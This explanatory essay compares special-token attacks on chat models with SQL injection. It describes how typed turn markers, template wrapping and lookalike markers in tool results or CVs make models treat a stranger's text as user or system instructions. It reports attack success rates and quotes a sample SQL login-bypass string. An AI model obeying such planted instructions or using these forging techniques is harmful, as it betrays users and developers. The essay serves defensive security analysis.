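# Special-Token Attacks on Chat Models: Structural Separation or Filtering, and What SQL Injection Teaches

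## What special tokens are and how text can imitate them

A chat model is a language model that replies to messages from people or programs. It receives the whole conversation as one long sequence, in which special tokens, vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure, mark where each message begins and ends. A special-token attack uses text that imitates these marks so that the model mistakes a stranger's words for a message from its user or developer. OpenAI was already comparing this fault with SQL injection in 2023. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Database programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a command first and supply the values separately. Whether the same remedy is possible for chat models depends on how text gets into them.

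### From text to numbers

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts the text into them. It cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a number called its token id. *LLM Tokenization*, a write-up of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains that the model uses each id to look up an embedding vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and feeds these vectors into the network. The network receives nothing else about the text except the order of the tokens. Two strings that look identical on a screen are therefore different inputs if their ids differ.

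According to *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, an English token covers three to four characters on average, and the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". The vocabulary has 151,646 entries. Of these, 151,643 come from byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together. The vocabulary also includes all individual bytes, so any text can be encoded in ordinary tokens. The remaining three entries are special tokens that mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn.

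### Chat templates

After its first training, a model can only continue text. Developers then train it to hold a conversation, using examples written in a fixed pattern called the chat template. In Qwen's template, each turn consists of a start-of-turn token, the name of a role, the content and an end-of-turn token, in that order. The role is "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. In the documentation's example, the system turn states that the model is a cat, the user turn contains a greeting, and the assistant turn contains a meow. When a reply is due, the software writes a start-of-turn token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

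Models that work as agents also call tools, such as a search engine or a mail client, and the results go into the same sequence. Qwen3 puts these results inside a user turn, between another pair of markers. Only those inner markers distinguish text from a stranger's web page from the user's own words.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes the model's final input as one flat sequence of token ids, in which a small reserved subset shows where the system's instructions stop and untrusted data starts. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple, correct rule for working out who is speaking: go back to the most recent special token and read the role name right after it. A two-layer network could do this. The role name is an ordinary word that can occur anywhere, so the rule depends on the special token before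 it, and outsiders who can produce that token can create a turn.

### One id or six

In theory, special tokens never occur in the input text, and their visible strings exist only for ease of reference, according to Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the earlier Qwen-7B model. But such a string, or marker, is made of ordinary keyboard characters, so somebody will eventually type it, maliciously or not.

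Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that the twelve-character start-of-turn marker of the Qwen3 models can reach the model in two ways. The tokenizer can recognise the marker and output the single reserved id that opens every genuine turn, or it can treat the characters as ordinary text and output six tokens. Both versions decode to the same text. The request, the served text and the audit log show the same string either way, so an engineer who reads the logs cannot tell which version the model got. The attacker cannot choose the version, because the attacker supplies characters and the tokenizer runs on the server.

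The Qwen-7B note shows the difference with a harmless line of code that prints the end-of-document marker. Encoded as plain text, the line becomes eight ids. If the tokenizer recognises the marker, the line becomes four ids, one of which is 151643, the first after the ordinary vocabulary. In that case, a programmer who pastes the line into a chat to ask about it puts an end-of-document signal in the middle of the question. Qwen calls the eight-id version correct. It was once the default, but the team dropped it because it clashed with common practice, which the note describes as unsafe.

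That practice is now nearly universal among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yang and colleagues examined 256 chat tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub, and with default settings every one turned a typed marker into its reserved id. Zhan and colleagues checked the next step in one version of vLLM, a common program for serving models, and found that six chat and tool markers all reached the model as reserved ids, whether they were in a user's message or a tool result. Neither result covers companies that serve their own models and can reject or re-encode such strings before the model receives them.

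### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of test cases in which the model carries out the attacker's instruction. The ChatInject attack, which Chang, Jun and Lee published in 2026, wraps an injected instruction in the model's own chat template. Zhan and colleagues report that this wrapping raised the success rate about sixfold, from 5.18% to 32.05%, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents.

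Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define "carries out" differently. In their main test, Zhan and colleagues count a success when the model's next output calls the tool that the attacker named. Yang and colleagues count one when a particular string appears in the output, which is a lower bar than getting an agent to do something. The rates also need a baseline. Edelman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of malicious requests planted in tool results and 28.6% of the same requests when the user made them directly. The model refused the planted requests at about its normal rate for bad requests, so the 29.7% figure does not show that it resisted the disguise as a user.

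That experiment used lookalikes, text that resembles a marker but does not produce the reserved id. In a simpler set of tasks by the same team, covering areas such as bank accounts, email and calendars, the lookalike attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. These figures are for an attacker who can put arbitrary text in the tool result, with no escaping by the tool.

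### Two attackers

Sometimes the attacker is the user. To get output that the developer has forbidden, the user can forge a system message that permits it, or an assistant turn in which the model has already agreed to provide it. This is a form of jailbreaking.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who takes no part in the chat. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the text is on a website that the model visits for the user. The user is the victim and probably never sees the injected text.

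Separating instructions from data can do more to protect the recruiter than to stop the jailbreaker. The model should never take instructions from a CV, so if the system knows for certain which tokens came from the CV, and the model obeys none of them, the outcome is right whatever the CV contains. But the model is meant to obey users. Separation can stop a user from forging a system message, which is useful because developers train current models on an instruction hierarchy, where the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank any in a tool result. The user can still ask in plain words, or invent a story that makes the request sound harmless, from a correctly labelled user turn. Labels don't help the model then, because it has to judge the request by its content.

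Even when text comes from a third party, the distinction between instructions and data is not always clear. In one ordinary task from Edelman and colleagues' tests, an assistant is told to read the latest email and, if it names a time and place, add the meeting to a calendar. The email is data, yet it properly affects what the assistant does. Knowing where the text came from establishes who gave the instruction, but not how much the text may influence the task.

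### The comparison with SQL injection

The comparison with SQL injection is as old as the term "prompt injection", which Willison (2025) traces to a social media post of 13 May 2022 asking whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "the equivalent of sql injection". GPT-3 took unstructured text, so there were no turn markers to forge. The markers came with ChatML, the chat format that OpenAI released in early March 2023 (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). OpenAI's description of ChatML, preserved in a copy by edwardzjl (2023, *openai's chat markup language*), shows a conversation in two notations. One is a list in which each special token is an object separate from the strings of text around it. The other is a single string that contains both the text and the markers. OpenAI labelled the single string unsafe and warned that it allows injections from user input "similar to SQL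 injections".

The warning, along with a safer notation, had been available for almost a year and a half when Karpathy brought it to a wider audience in an August 2024 post, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. He objected to tokenizers that look for markers in the input string, which he called equivalent to SQL injection at its worst. When he ran a string containing an end-of-text marker through the Llama 3 tokenizer with its default settings, the reserved id appeared in the middle of the result. The model then receives an arrangement of special tokens unlike the chats it trained on, with what Karpathy called undefined outcomes. He advised programmers to add special tokens explicitly, through a separate path, and never to create them by parsing strings. He guessed that around half of existing code had bugs of this kind. Nobody seems to have checked that guess directly.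 The audit of 256 tokenizers measured default settings, which a careful application can override.

Willison (2024), under the same title, wrote that the post cleared up something that had confused him for most of a year. He added an example from Microsoft's Phi-3, where the assistant marker can again be either one reserved id or six ordinary tokens. Both men thought that the standard library function that fills in a chat template would probably handle the problem, and Willison asked for confirmation. But Yang and colleagues found that 99.6% of their tokenizers still produce the reserved id through that function.

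Karpathy's separate path has the shape of a parameterised query, and it suggests an argument for giving up on filtering, that is, on removing, masking or rejecting suspicious strings. The argument has four premises:

1. Filtering failed against SQL injection because it tried to recognise bad input.
2. Parameterised queries worked because they separate instructions from data.
3. A forged special token is the same fault as SQL injection.
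4. The same separation is available for chat models.

The two premises about databases are less disputed. Willison (2025), in *18 posts tagged “sql-injection”*, holds that parameterised queries fully protect a system when programmers apply them correctly, and that a defence that worked 99% of the time would have left no database safe. David C agrees about the queries and is similarly wary of lists of phrases forbidden in prompts, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

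The first problem is with the third premise. Willison (2025) traces prompt injection to models' inability to consider the source of the tokens they process, because everything arrives joined together, as in a classic SQL injection. David C starts from much the same observation but concludes that the comparison is dangerous, because a database engine handles commands and values differently, while a model only predicts the next token. Engineers who think of SQL will therefore expect a complete fix that may never come. Both are writing about prompt injection in general, though, and a forged special token is a narrower case. The sequence does contain a boundary, the reserved id, and the fault is that typed text can produce it. The third premise looks strong for forged tokens but much weaker for lookalikes, where the tokenizer works correctly and the model still goes wrong.

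The fourth premise depends on where the separation has to hold. Yang and colleagues call the route from text to reserved ids the one part of prompt injection that can be blocked with a guarantee. Their guarantee doesn't cover instructions that persuade the model in plain language, which get through as before. Training determines how the model treats the ids once they arrive. Edelman and colleagues argue that ordinary training conversations give roughly equal reward to several ways of identifying the speaker. A model can look for the special token, or it can go by style, assuming that short requests come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools. Both methods give the right answer in nearly every normal conversation, and they give different answers only when somebody writes a tool result that sounds like a user.

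## Why filtering and escaping did not stop SQL injection

### A login form and its query

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. A website that checks logins typically keeps a command with gaps in it, fills the gaps with whatever the visitor typed, and sends the result to the database as one string. Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, a paper from 2006, use the textbook example:

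`SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='…' AND password='…'`

This asks for every account whose name and password match what the visitor typed. The quotation marks tell the database where each value starts and stops, but they are ordinary characters, and a visitor can type them too. Suppose someone enters the name "badguy" and, as the password, a quotation mark followed by a little SQL. The database then receives this condition:

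`name='badguy' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'`

The typed quotation mark ends the password early, so the rest of the visitor's text becomes part of the command. SQL applies AND before OR, so the database selects accounts where the name is "badguy" and the password is empty, or where the letter a equals itself. The second condition is true of every account, so the visitor gets in without a password.

The database correctly carried out a valid command. The fault is that the application handled the query as plain text, while the database parsed it as a structured command. Nothing in the finished string records which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

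### What counts as an injection

Before a database runs a command, it parses the command into a tree that represents its grammatical structure. The whole condition is one node, each comparison is a smaller node below it, and the individual names, values and symbols are the leaves. An ordinary password fills one string value in this tree, but the attacker's text covers the end of one value, an OR and most of another comparison, so no single node contains exactly that text.

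Su and Wassermann built the first formal definition of SQL injection on this difference. They treat a web application as a function *P* that takes inputs *i*₁ to *i*ₙ, may pass each one through a filter *f*, and joins the results with fixed strings to make a query *q*. A set *U* lists the kinds of grammatical unit that a visitor may supply, such as string values and numbers. The query is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

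1. *q* has a valid parse tree, so the database would run it.
2. For at least one input *i*ₖ, the filtered text *f*ₖ(*i*ₖ) appears in *q*, but no node of a kind listed in *U* has exactly that text beneath it.

Su and Wassermann's definition of an attack depends on where the input falls in the query's syntax, not on forbidden words or bad intentions. The words "DROP TABLE employee", which can delete a table, are a command in one position and a harmless string value in another, so nobody can classify them without seeing the rest of the query. The definition is strict enough that if a program let visitors type a comparison such as "> 5" after a column name, every such input would count as an attack, because in the usual grammar no node of the parse tree contains the operator and the number without the column. Su and Wassermann accept this because they had never seen a real program built that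 way.

### The record from 1998

The first public description of SQL injection, rain.forest.puppy's *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998. It showed that visitors to a website could add their own commands to those the site sent to Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had already reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. *Data-mining with SQL Injection and Inference* (Litchfield, 2005) traces the term "SQL injection" to an FAQ that Chip Andrews published in October 2000, although the security organisation SANS began using the term at about the same time.

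Litchfield's company found the flaw in six out of ten new database-backed web applications it assessed for clients in 2003 and 2004. Those clients were not a random sample, but the figure suggests that five years of publicity had achieved little. David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010 and says a decade of breaches led to better defaults, after which SQL injection became rare in websites. Programmers had filters and escaping throughout this period. The Phrack article described both an automatic escaping mechanism and a way around it.

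### Forbidden words and characters

A blacklist rejects input that contains particular strings, such as SQL keywords or quotation marks. It misses variants because there are many ways to write the same thing in SQL. For example, an attacker can avoid quotation marks by building text from character codes. Filters can also interfere with each other. If a program checks for forbidden words before it deletes quotation marks, an attacker can split a forbidden word with a quotation mark to pass the check, and the deletion then restores the word.

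Blacklists also reject legitimate input. Su and Wassermann point out that banning single quotation marks shuts out anyone named O'Brian. In *19 posts tagged “sql-injection”*, Willison makes the same point about Tim O'Reilly, and in 2012 he called input validation a red herring as a defence against injection. He thought it sensible to check that a date field contains a date, but injection attacks often go through names and comments, where people must be free to type almost anything.

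### Escaping that does not fit its place

Escaping lets the character through and changes how the database reads it. In standard SQL, two single quotation marks in a row inside a string value stand for one literal quotation mark, so a program can send O'Brian as O''Brian without ending the value. The web language PHP had a feature called magic quotes that escaped input automatically and was on by default. In 2002 Willison passed on a claim from a web forum that this made PHP virtually immune to SQL injection.

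Escaping a quotation mark only helps if the value stands between quotation marks, and numbers in SQL don't. rain.forest.puppy demonstrated this in 1998 with an online telephone directory. It used IDC files, a Microsoft format for simple database pages, which doubled quotation marks automatically. That protected searches by name, but in a search by number the database parsed whatever followed the digits as more SQL. Eight years later, Su and Wassermann used an online shop with the same fault as their main example. Its programmer had escaped both the customer's name and the credit card type, but the card type was a number, so a visitor could add a condition that was always true and see every card number in the table.

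In both cases the escaping code did what its programmers intended, but they had written it for text in a different position in the query. rain.forest.puppy advised programmers to put quotation marks around every string and double any quotation marks inside it, adding that "this protects everything". Programmers were also to check that numbers contained only digits. The last recommendation, introduced as "best of all", was to stop building raw SQL and pass the visitor's values as parameters.

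### Characters that the two sides divide differently

Escaping can fail even between quotation marks if the application and the database divide the text into characters differently. Computers store text as bytes, and many encodings use two or more bytes for some characters. In 2006, much of the escaping code in applications processed text one byte at a time.

The PostgreSQL wiki's *8.1.4 et. al. Security Release Technical Info* describes two resulting faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. In the first, the attacker sends an incomplete character just before a quotation mark. The escaping code treats the incomplete character as a separate byte and adds an escape character before the quotation mark. The server then reads the escape character as the second half of the incomplete character, so the quotation mark is left unprotected and ends the value. The second fault affected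 several East Asian encodings, in which the byte for a backslash can also be the second half of an ordinary character. A program that escaped with backslashes could therefore misread half a character as a backslash, or complete a character by adding a backslash.

PostgreSQL's developers considered making applications and the server always interpret text the same way, but judged this unworkable because so many programmers had written their own escaping code. Instead, they changed the server to reject all invalidly encoded text and, in the affected encodings, quotation marks escaped with a backslash. The second measure was only partial, because in some attacks the backslash became part of another character and the server received a valid query. Applications that sent untrusted values separately from the command were never vulnerable. For other applications, PostgreSQL's *Release 8.1.4* (2006)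 recommended replacing handwritten escaping with library functions such as PQescapeStringConn().

### Stored values and forgotten calls

Su and Wassermann also mention second-order attacks, in which harmful text is stored in the database and does its damage later. Suppose someone registers a username that contains a quotation mark and some SQL. The application escapes the name correctly, but the escaping only affects that command, so the database stores the name as typed. Months later the person changes their password. The application fetches the username from its own database and joins it into a new command without escaping it, because the programmer assumed that stored data was safe. The SQL in the name can now make the command change somebody else's password.

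To prevent this, programmers have to escape a value every time it enters a command, wherever it comes from. One of Su and Wassermann's test programs, an online bookstore with about 9,000 lines of code, took in outside data at 121 points and generated complete queries at 56. An attacker needs only one place where the programmers forgot to escape a value. In April 2008 an automated attack infected thousands of web servers by adding hostile code to every text field in their databases, and Willison noted that a single hole was likely to be enough.

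### A flaw in the escaping functions themselves

The library functions were supposed to handle these details for programmers, but PostgreSQL had to repair PQescapeStringConn() almost nineteen years after recommending it. PostgreSQL's advisory *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) lists four escaping functions that failed to neutralise quotation marks in invalidly encoded text. The flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity and affected every supported version until the release of 13 February 2025. Attackers could exploit it only where an application used the functions' output to build input for psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program.

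Stephen Fewer of the security company Rapid7 discovered the PostgreSQL flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "incorrect assumption" that input is safe once PostgreSQL's own routines have escaped it. An attacker could also use the flaw to run other programs on the same computer, because psql accepts commands that do this. In every scenario Rapid7 tested, taking over the BeyondTrust software also required the PostgreSQL flaw, so Rapid7 inferred that the attackers had used it. SecurityWeek reported that the attacks on BeyondTrust's product had compromised machines at the US Treasury.

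PostgreSQL wrote in its advisory that the functions failed to neutralise the text, but Rapid7 concluded in its technical analysis that the same input was correctly escaped and that the flaw was in how psql handles invalid bytes. Both accounts make sense, because the escaped string was safe for the server but unsafe for psql. According to PostgreSQL's *Release 17.3* (2025), an application could safely send the string straight to the server, which checks the encoding. The danger came from psql and other software between the application and the server, which had never checked the encoding carefully.

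The repaired functions check the encoding themselves, but this protects an application only if the function, the server and everything between them use the same encoding. A week later, PostgreSQL (2025) issued another update because the repaired functions ignored limits on string length and sometimes crashed.

In December 2025 Willison described a later case, an attack on the analytics platform PostHog that combined several flaws, including an escaping bug in ClickHouse, a database that can pass queries on to PostgreSQL.

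### Two readings of one string

Most of these failures occur because the filter and the database interpret the same string by different rules. A blacklist matches words without parsing the grammar that the database uses. Doubling quotation marks works only if the value is inside quotes, but the query may use it as an unquoted number. In the cases from 2006 and 2025, the programs differed even on which characters the string contained. Second-order injection is a variation in which the string is escaped correctly for its first interpretation but not escaped again for the second. Forgetting to call the escaping function is a different kind of failure, which would occur even if the function were perfect, because each programmer has to remember to use it.

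Blacklists failed against SQL injection because they relied on recognising bad input. Escaping failed because it relied on predicting how another program would read the result. It didn't involve recognising bad input, since it treats every quotation mark alike, whether it comes from an attacker or from a user named O'Brian. The case for giving up on filtering in chat models started from only the first of these reasons, and its premise needs to cover the second too.

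Su and Wassermann's defence, SQLCHECK, supports the diagnosis because it is a filter that analyses queries by the rules of SQL. It places marks around each input, and these stay in place while the application assembles the query. SQLCHECK then parses the query with a version of the SQL grammar that accepts marked text only as a complete unit of a permitted kind. If the query parses, SQLCHECK removes the marks and sends the query to the database. Otherwise, it blocks the query. In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, SQLCHECK stopped all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests. It took about three milliseconds per query.

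The attacks in this test came from lists of known exploits, and nobody had designed them to beat SQLCHECK. An attacker who knew the design could target its marks, which were random four-letter strings, and try combinations until he found and forged them. Su and Wassermann proposed escaping any marks that appeared in the input. Even a filter with the right grammar therefore still needed escaping, because it marked boundaries with characters that a visitor could type.

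### Filtering as a second layer

Su and Wassermann say that filters cannot guarantee security but are better than leaving input unregulated. They mention two commercial products, AppShield and InterDo, which were early web application firewalls. Such a firewall blocks requests that look like attacks before they reach the website. Its main advantage is that the operator can add a rule without changing the application, which may belong to another company or be something no one there understands anymore.

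PostgreSQL's developers reasoned similarly in 2006, when they decided that they could not wait for every application to fix its escaping. The server's encoding check was a second layer behind that escaping, and in 2025 it made the flawed functions harmless for applications that sent those functions' output directly to the server. BeyondTrust patched its own software in December 2024, and the patch also blocked the PostgreSQL flaw, weeks before anyone had reported it to PostgreSQL. But the patch protected only BeyondTrust's products, and other software that passed escaped text to psql remained exposed until February 2025.

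A filter works best where the range of legitimate values is narrow. For example, rain.forest.puppy's check that a telephone number contains only digits keeps SQL out of that field. With free text, a filter can block legitimate text, even when it is only a second layer of protection. In December 2025, the publishing platform Substack repeatedly failed to save an issue of Willison's newsletter that quoted the attack on PostHog in full, apparently because a filter classified the quotation as a real attack. Substack showed only a "Network error", and the newsletter went out two days late, after Willison had deleted the example.

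## What parameterised queries guarantee and where the guarantee ends

A parameterised query needs no filtering or escaping, because the visitor's text never becomes part of the command. The usual form is the prepared statement, a command that the database parses before it receives any values. The popular database MySQL added prepared statements in 2004, according to an alert by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024).

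### Parse, Bind and Execute

PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* describes two ways to send a command to the server. In the simple way, the application sends one message containing the whole command as text, with any values already in it. The extended way takes three main messages:

1. Parse contains the text of the command, with placeholders such as $1 and $2 where the values will go. The server parses this text and keeps the result as a prepared statement. The application can specify the data type of each placeholder, and otherwise the server tries to infer it.
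2. Bind names the prepared statement and supplies a value for each placeholder, separately from the command text.
3. Execute runs the statement with those values.

The text in a Parse message can contain only one statement, whereas a simple message can contain several, separated by semicolons. PostgreSQL's stated reason for the limit is that several statements would complicate the protocol. The limit also helps with security, because an attacker who gets text into the command can't simply add a second command.

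### The login query again

With placeholders, the login query from the textbook example becomes:

`SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name=$1 AND password=$2`

The server parses this before the visitor's text arrives. The resulting tree has one condition made of two comparisons, each between a column and a placeholder. The Bind message then supplies "badguy" as the name and, as the password, the quotation mark and the SQL that let the attacker in before. The server treats the whole password as one string, so the quotation mark and the OR are ordinary characters in it. This string doesn't match the password stored for "badguy", so the server returns no accounts.

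The same reasoning covers every possible value, since it doesn't depend on what the value contains. Suppose *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the programmer's pieces of text, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the visitor's values, and *q* is the command with placeholders. The two methods are then:

- Joining strings: run(parse(*s*₀ + *v*₁ + *s*₁ + *v*₂ + *s*₂))
- Binding values: run(parse(*q*), *v*₁, *v*₂)

The parse tree depends on the values in the first case, but only on *q*, which the programmer wrote, in the second. By Su and Wassermann's definition, an injection needs some of the visitor's input to appear in the query. None appears in the second case, so there can be no injection under that definition.

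Binding removes the need to double the quotation mark in O'Brian's name, and it also handles the cases where escaping failed. A placeholder for a number accepts only a number, so the server rejects SQL that follows the digits. A stored username that contains SQL does no harm when the application later uses it in another command, as long as that command binds it too.

A bound value can still affect how the server runs a query. PostgreSQL usually plans the query, including which index to use, when it processes the Bind message, and the plan may depend on the values. This can change how long the query takes but not what the query means. Binding also doesn't make a value harmless. Someone who types a stolen password still gets in, and the database stores a comment containing hostile browser code exactly as the attacker wrote it. The website has to stop that code from running when it displays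 the comment.

### Four conditions

Parameterised queries work because databases and ordinary applications meet four conditions:

1. The values have a separate channel, so the server doesn't have to look for the boundary between command and value in the text.
2. The server reads the command by an exact grammar, which gives each placeholder a definite position in the parse tree.
3. The server never executes a value. It stores it, compares it or calculates with it.
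4. The application does not need the database to interpret the value as part of the command.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) emphasise the grammar in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A prepared statement can separate code from data because a parser distinguishes them, and they argue that natural language offers nothing similar. David C puts more weight on the third condition. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.

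The fourth condition is about the application, which must need the user's input only as data. A login form only needs the database to check whether two strings are equal, but a program that lets analysts write their own queries needs the database to parse what they type. Binding that text as a parameter would keep the query from running. Separation therefore can't protect such a program, which has to limit what the user's account can read or change.

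### Parts of a command that are not values

Ordinary websites sometimes let visitors choose part of a command. A shop may let customers sort products by price or name, in ascending or descending order. The sort column is a name and the direction is a keyword, and neither is a value. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) notes that programmers cannot bind table and column names, so they have to put them directly into the command.

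A program can safely let a visitor choose the column to sort by if it keeps a list of permitted columns and uses the visitor's choice only to pick one. The column name that goes into the command is then text the programmer wrote. This is a filter, but it is reliable because a shop has only a few columns worth sorting by, and the program can list them all.

Untrusted text can also get into a command whose values are all bound correctly. This happened in Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, which disclosed the flaw on 20 May 2026. Searchlight Cyber's *Keys to the Kingdom* (2026) traces it to a loop that wrote a named placeholder for each value in a list. Drupal formed each name from the value's key in the list, assuming that the keys were 0, 1, 2 and so on. But visitors could choose the keys, and Drupal copied them into the command text before binding any values. Attackers needed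 no account, but only sites using PostgreSQL were at risk, because Drupal numbered the placeholders itself on other databases.

The repair added seven lines of code that replaced the visitor's keys with consecutive numbers. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2026) includes a CISA assessment, dated three days after the disclosure, that lists exploitation as active.

WordPress had a different problem in July 2026. Rapid7 found that WordPress put the setting for excluding certain authors from a list of posts straight into raw SQL if it arrived as a single string. A validation step normally rejected such strings, but a second flaw, in the code that handles several requests at once, could cause WordPress to process a request under the wrong rules and skip the validation. The SQL command's safety had depended on a filter in another part of the program, and that filter failed because of a bug unrelated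 to SQL.

Together the two flaws allowed an attacker without an account to take over a site. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls this the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core code in nearly a decade. On 17 July, Wordfence gave paying customers of its WordPress firewall a rule against the attack but told them it did not replace the patch. Ullrich's *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw by 20 July.

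As Willison points out, a programmer who learns of a faulty query can fix it and is fully protected again. With a list of forbidden words, fixing one bypass gives little assurance that the next will fail. But a programmer can only fix the faulty queries that somebody has found, so in a large program the guarantee holds for each correct query, not for the whole program.

### Commands built inside the database

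A stored procedure is a program that the database keeps and runs on request. An application can call one safely with bound values. But if the procedure then joins a value to text of its own and runs the result as a new command, the value is parsed as part of that command and injection is possible again. This happens inside the database, so someone checking the application's code won't see it.

The ClickHouse escaping bug used in the attack on PostHog was closely related. The ClickHouse function that queries PostgreSQL has to write a PostgreSQL command. In Willison's account, text in one of the function's arguments ended that command early and added others, including one that made PostgreSQL run a program on the computer hosting it. The PHP manual's *SQL Injection* page recommends binding all data through prepared statements but warns that parameterised queries alone do not entirely prevent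 SQL injection.

### Drivers that imitate preparation

Programs communicate with a database through a library called a driver, and some drivers only imitate prepared statements. PDO, one of the most common PHP database libraries, does this for MySQL by default. The programmer writes a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, but PDO escapes the values, inserts them into the command and sends MySQL the result as a single string.

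PT SWARM's *Hack the elephant one bite at a time* shows the difference between emulated and native prepared statements in MySQL's log. A short program binds the number 1 to a placeholder. With emulation on, the log records a complete text query with the number in quotation marks. With emulation off, PDO sends the command and the value in separate steps. A programmer who reads only the line that binds the value cannot tell which will happen.

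To imitate parameterised queries, PDO has to find the placeholders in the SQL. A question mark is a placeholder in some positions and an ordinary character in others, such as inside a comment, so PDO uses its own SQL parser to tell them apart. But hashkitten showed that this parser and the database sometimes read the same string by different rules, as also happens with escaping.

hashkitten used the disagreement to set a problem in a hacking competition, which only one team solved. The program in question let visitors choose a column, escaped the column's name correctly and bound the only value. With a specially constructed column name, an attacker could make PDO mistake part of the name for a placeholder. PDO then inserted the value there, where escaping meant for a string gave no protection. The risk was greater before PHP 8.4, because earlier versions used one parser, based on MySQL's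 rules, for every kind of database. If a programmer switched imitation on for PostgreSQL, a query that was perfectly safe by PostgreSQL's rules could become vulnerable.

The attack requires some visitor-controlled text in the command itself, even if the programmer has escaped it. hashkitten describes a simple PDO query with fixed text and one bound value as safe, and advises programmers never to combine hand-built SQL with bound values while imitation is on. Turning imitation off also stops the attack. Imitation is usually safe, but only because PDO's parser and escaping code usually handle the query correctly, whereas a real prepared statement is safe whatever the value contains.

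### Errors in the length of a message

A server that receives values separately must still determine where each message ends. PostgreSQL's messages start with one byte for the type and four bytes for the length, followed by the contents. The server counts bytes instead of looking for a closing character, so an attacker has no delimiter to forge inside the value. However, four bytes cannot hold a length above 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion.

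At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, Paul Gerste of the security company Sonar showed what happens when a driver ignores this limit. *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (Gerste, 2025), a later version of the talk, explains that the faulty drivers cut off the part of the number that does not fit, so a message of length *L* is sent with a stated length of *L* mod 2³². A message slightly longer than four gigabytes can therefore have a stated length of only a few bytes. The server reads those few bytes and interprets the rest of the attacker's text as new messages, which can contain entire SQL commands. One of Gerste's examples is pgx, a driver for the Go language, where the fault was in the code that writes the Bind message, the message that keeps values separate from the command.

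Gerste lists 13 PostgreSQL drivers, of which 11 had the fault, but attackers could exploit it in only five, partly because some programming languages don't allow strings long enough for the attack. The developers of pgx and of Npgsql, a driver for Microsoft's .NET, fixed their code within months of his warnings in February 2024, but a year later his slides still listed three Go drivers without a fix. Harbor, a system that stores packaged programs, used pgx, and attackers could exploit its default configuration without logging in until its developers updated the driver. After the talk, RustSec's *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* reported similar code in SQLx, a driver for the Rust language, which its developers fixed in version 0.8.1.

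Websites can block the attack by limiting the size of requests, but Willison points out that this is harder than it sounds. Some servers measure a request before decompressing it, and limits on ordinary requests may not apply to WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions.

These errors threaten the idea of separation less than Gerste's title suggests. The driver can check a message's length before sending it, and that one check protects every application that uses the driver, whatever values it sends.

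### How common SQL injection is now

SQL injection is second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before. However, David C wrote in the month the list was published that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites.

MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number and average severity of their CVE records, which are public entries for individual software flaws. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the latest ranking covers 39,080 records, and the number attributed to SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year. This is partly because records of almost every kind increased, and MITRE also points to changes in how records are classified. A database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 27,704 records for SQL injection in total.

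The rising count does not contradict David C. A CVE record describes a flaw in a product, whether the product has ten users or ten million, and the count also rises when more people look for flaws. Code that a company writes only for its own website usually gets no record. Testing David C's statement would require the share of websites with the flaw, the kind of figure Litchfield gave for new applications two decades ago. David C gives no such figure, and it can't be calculated from CVE records.

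Data on actual attacks give him some support. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and MITRE counted 182 of them between June 2024 and June 2025. In the 2025 ranking, which covers roughly the same period, only four were SQL injections, compared with 20 injections into operating-system commands and 14 uses of memory that the program had already released. SQL injection therefore accounts for far less known exploitation than its second place suggests.

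However, one exploited flaw can do enormous damage. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product from Progress Software. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's estimate that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, most of whom had no part in writing the faulty code.

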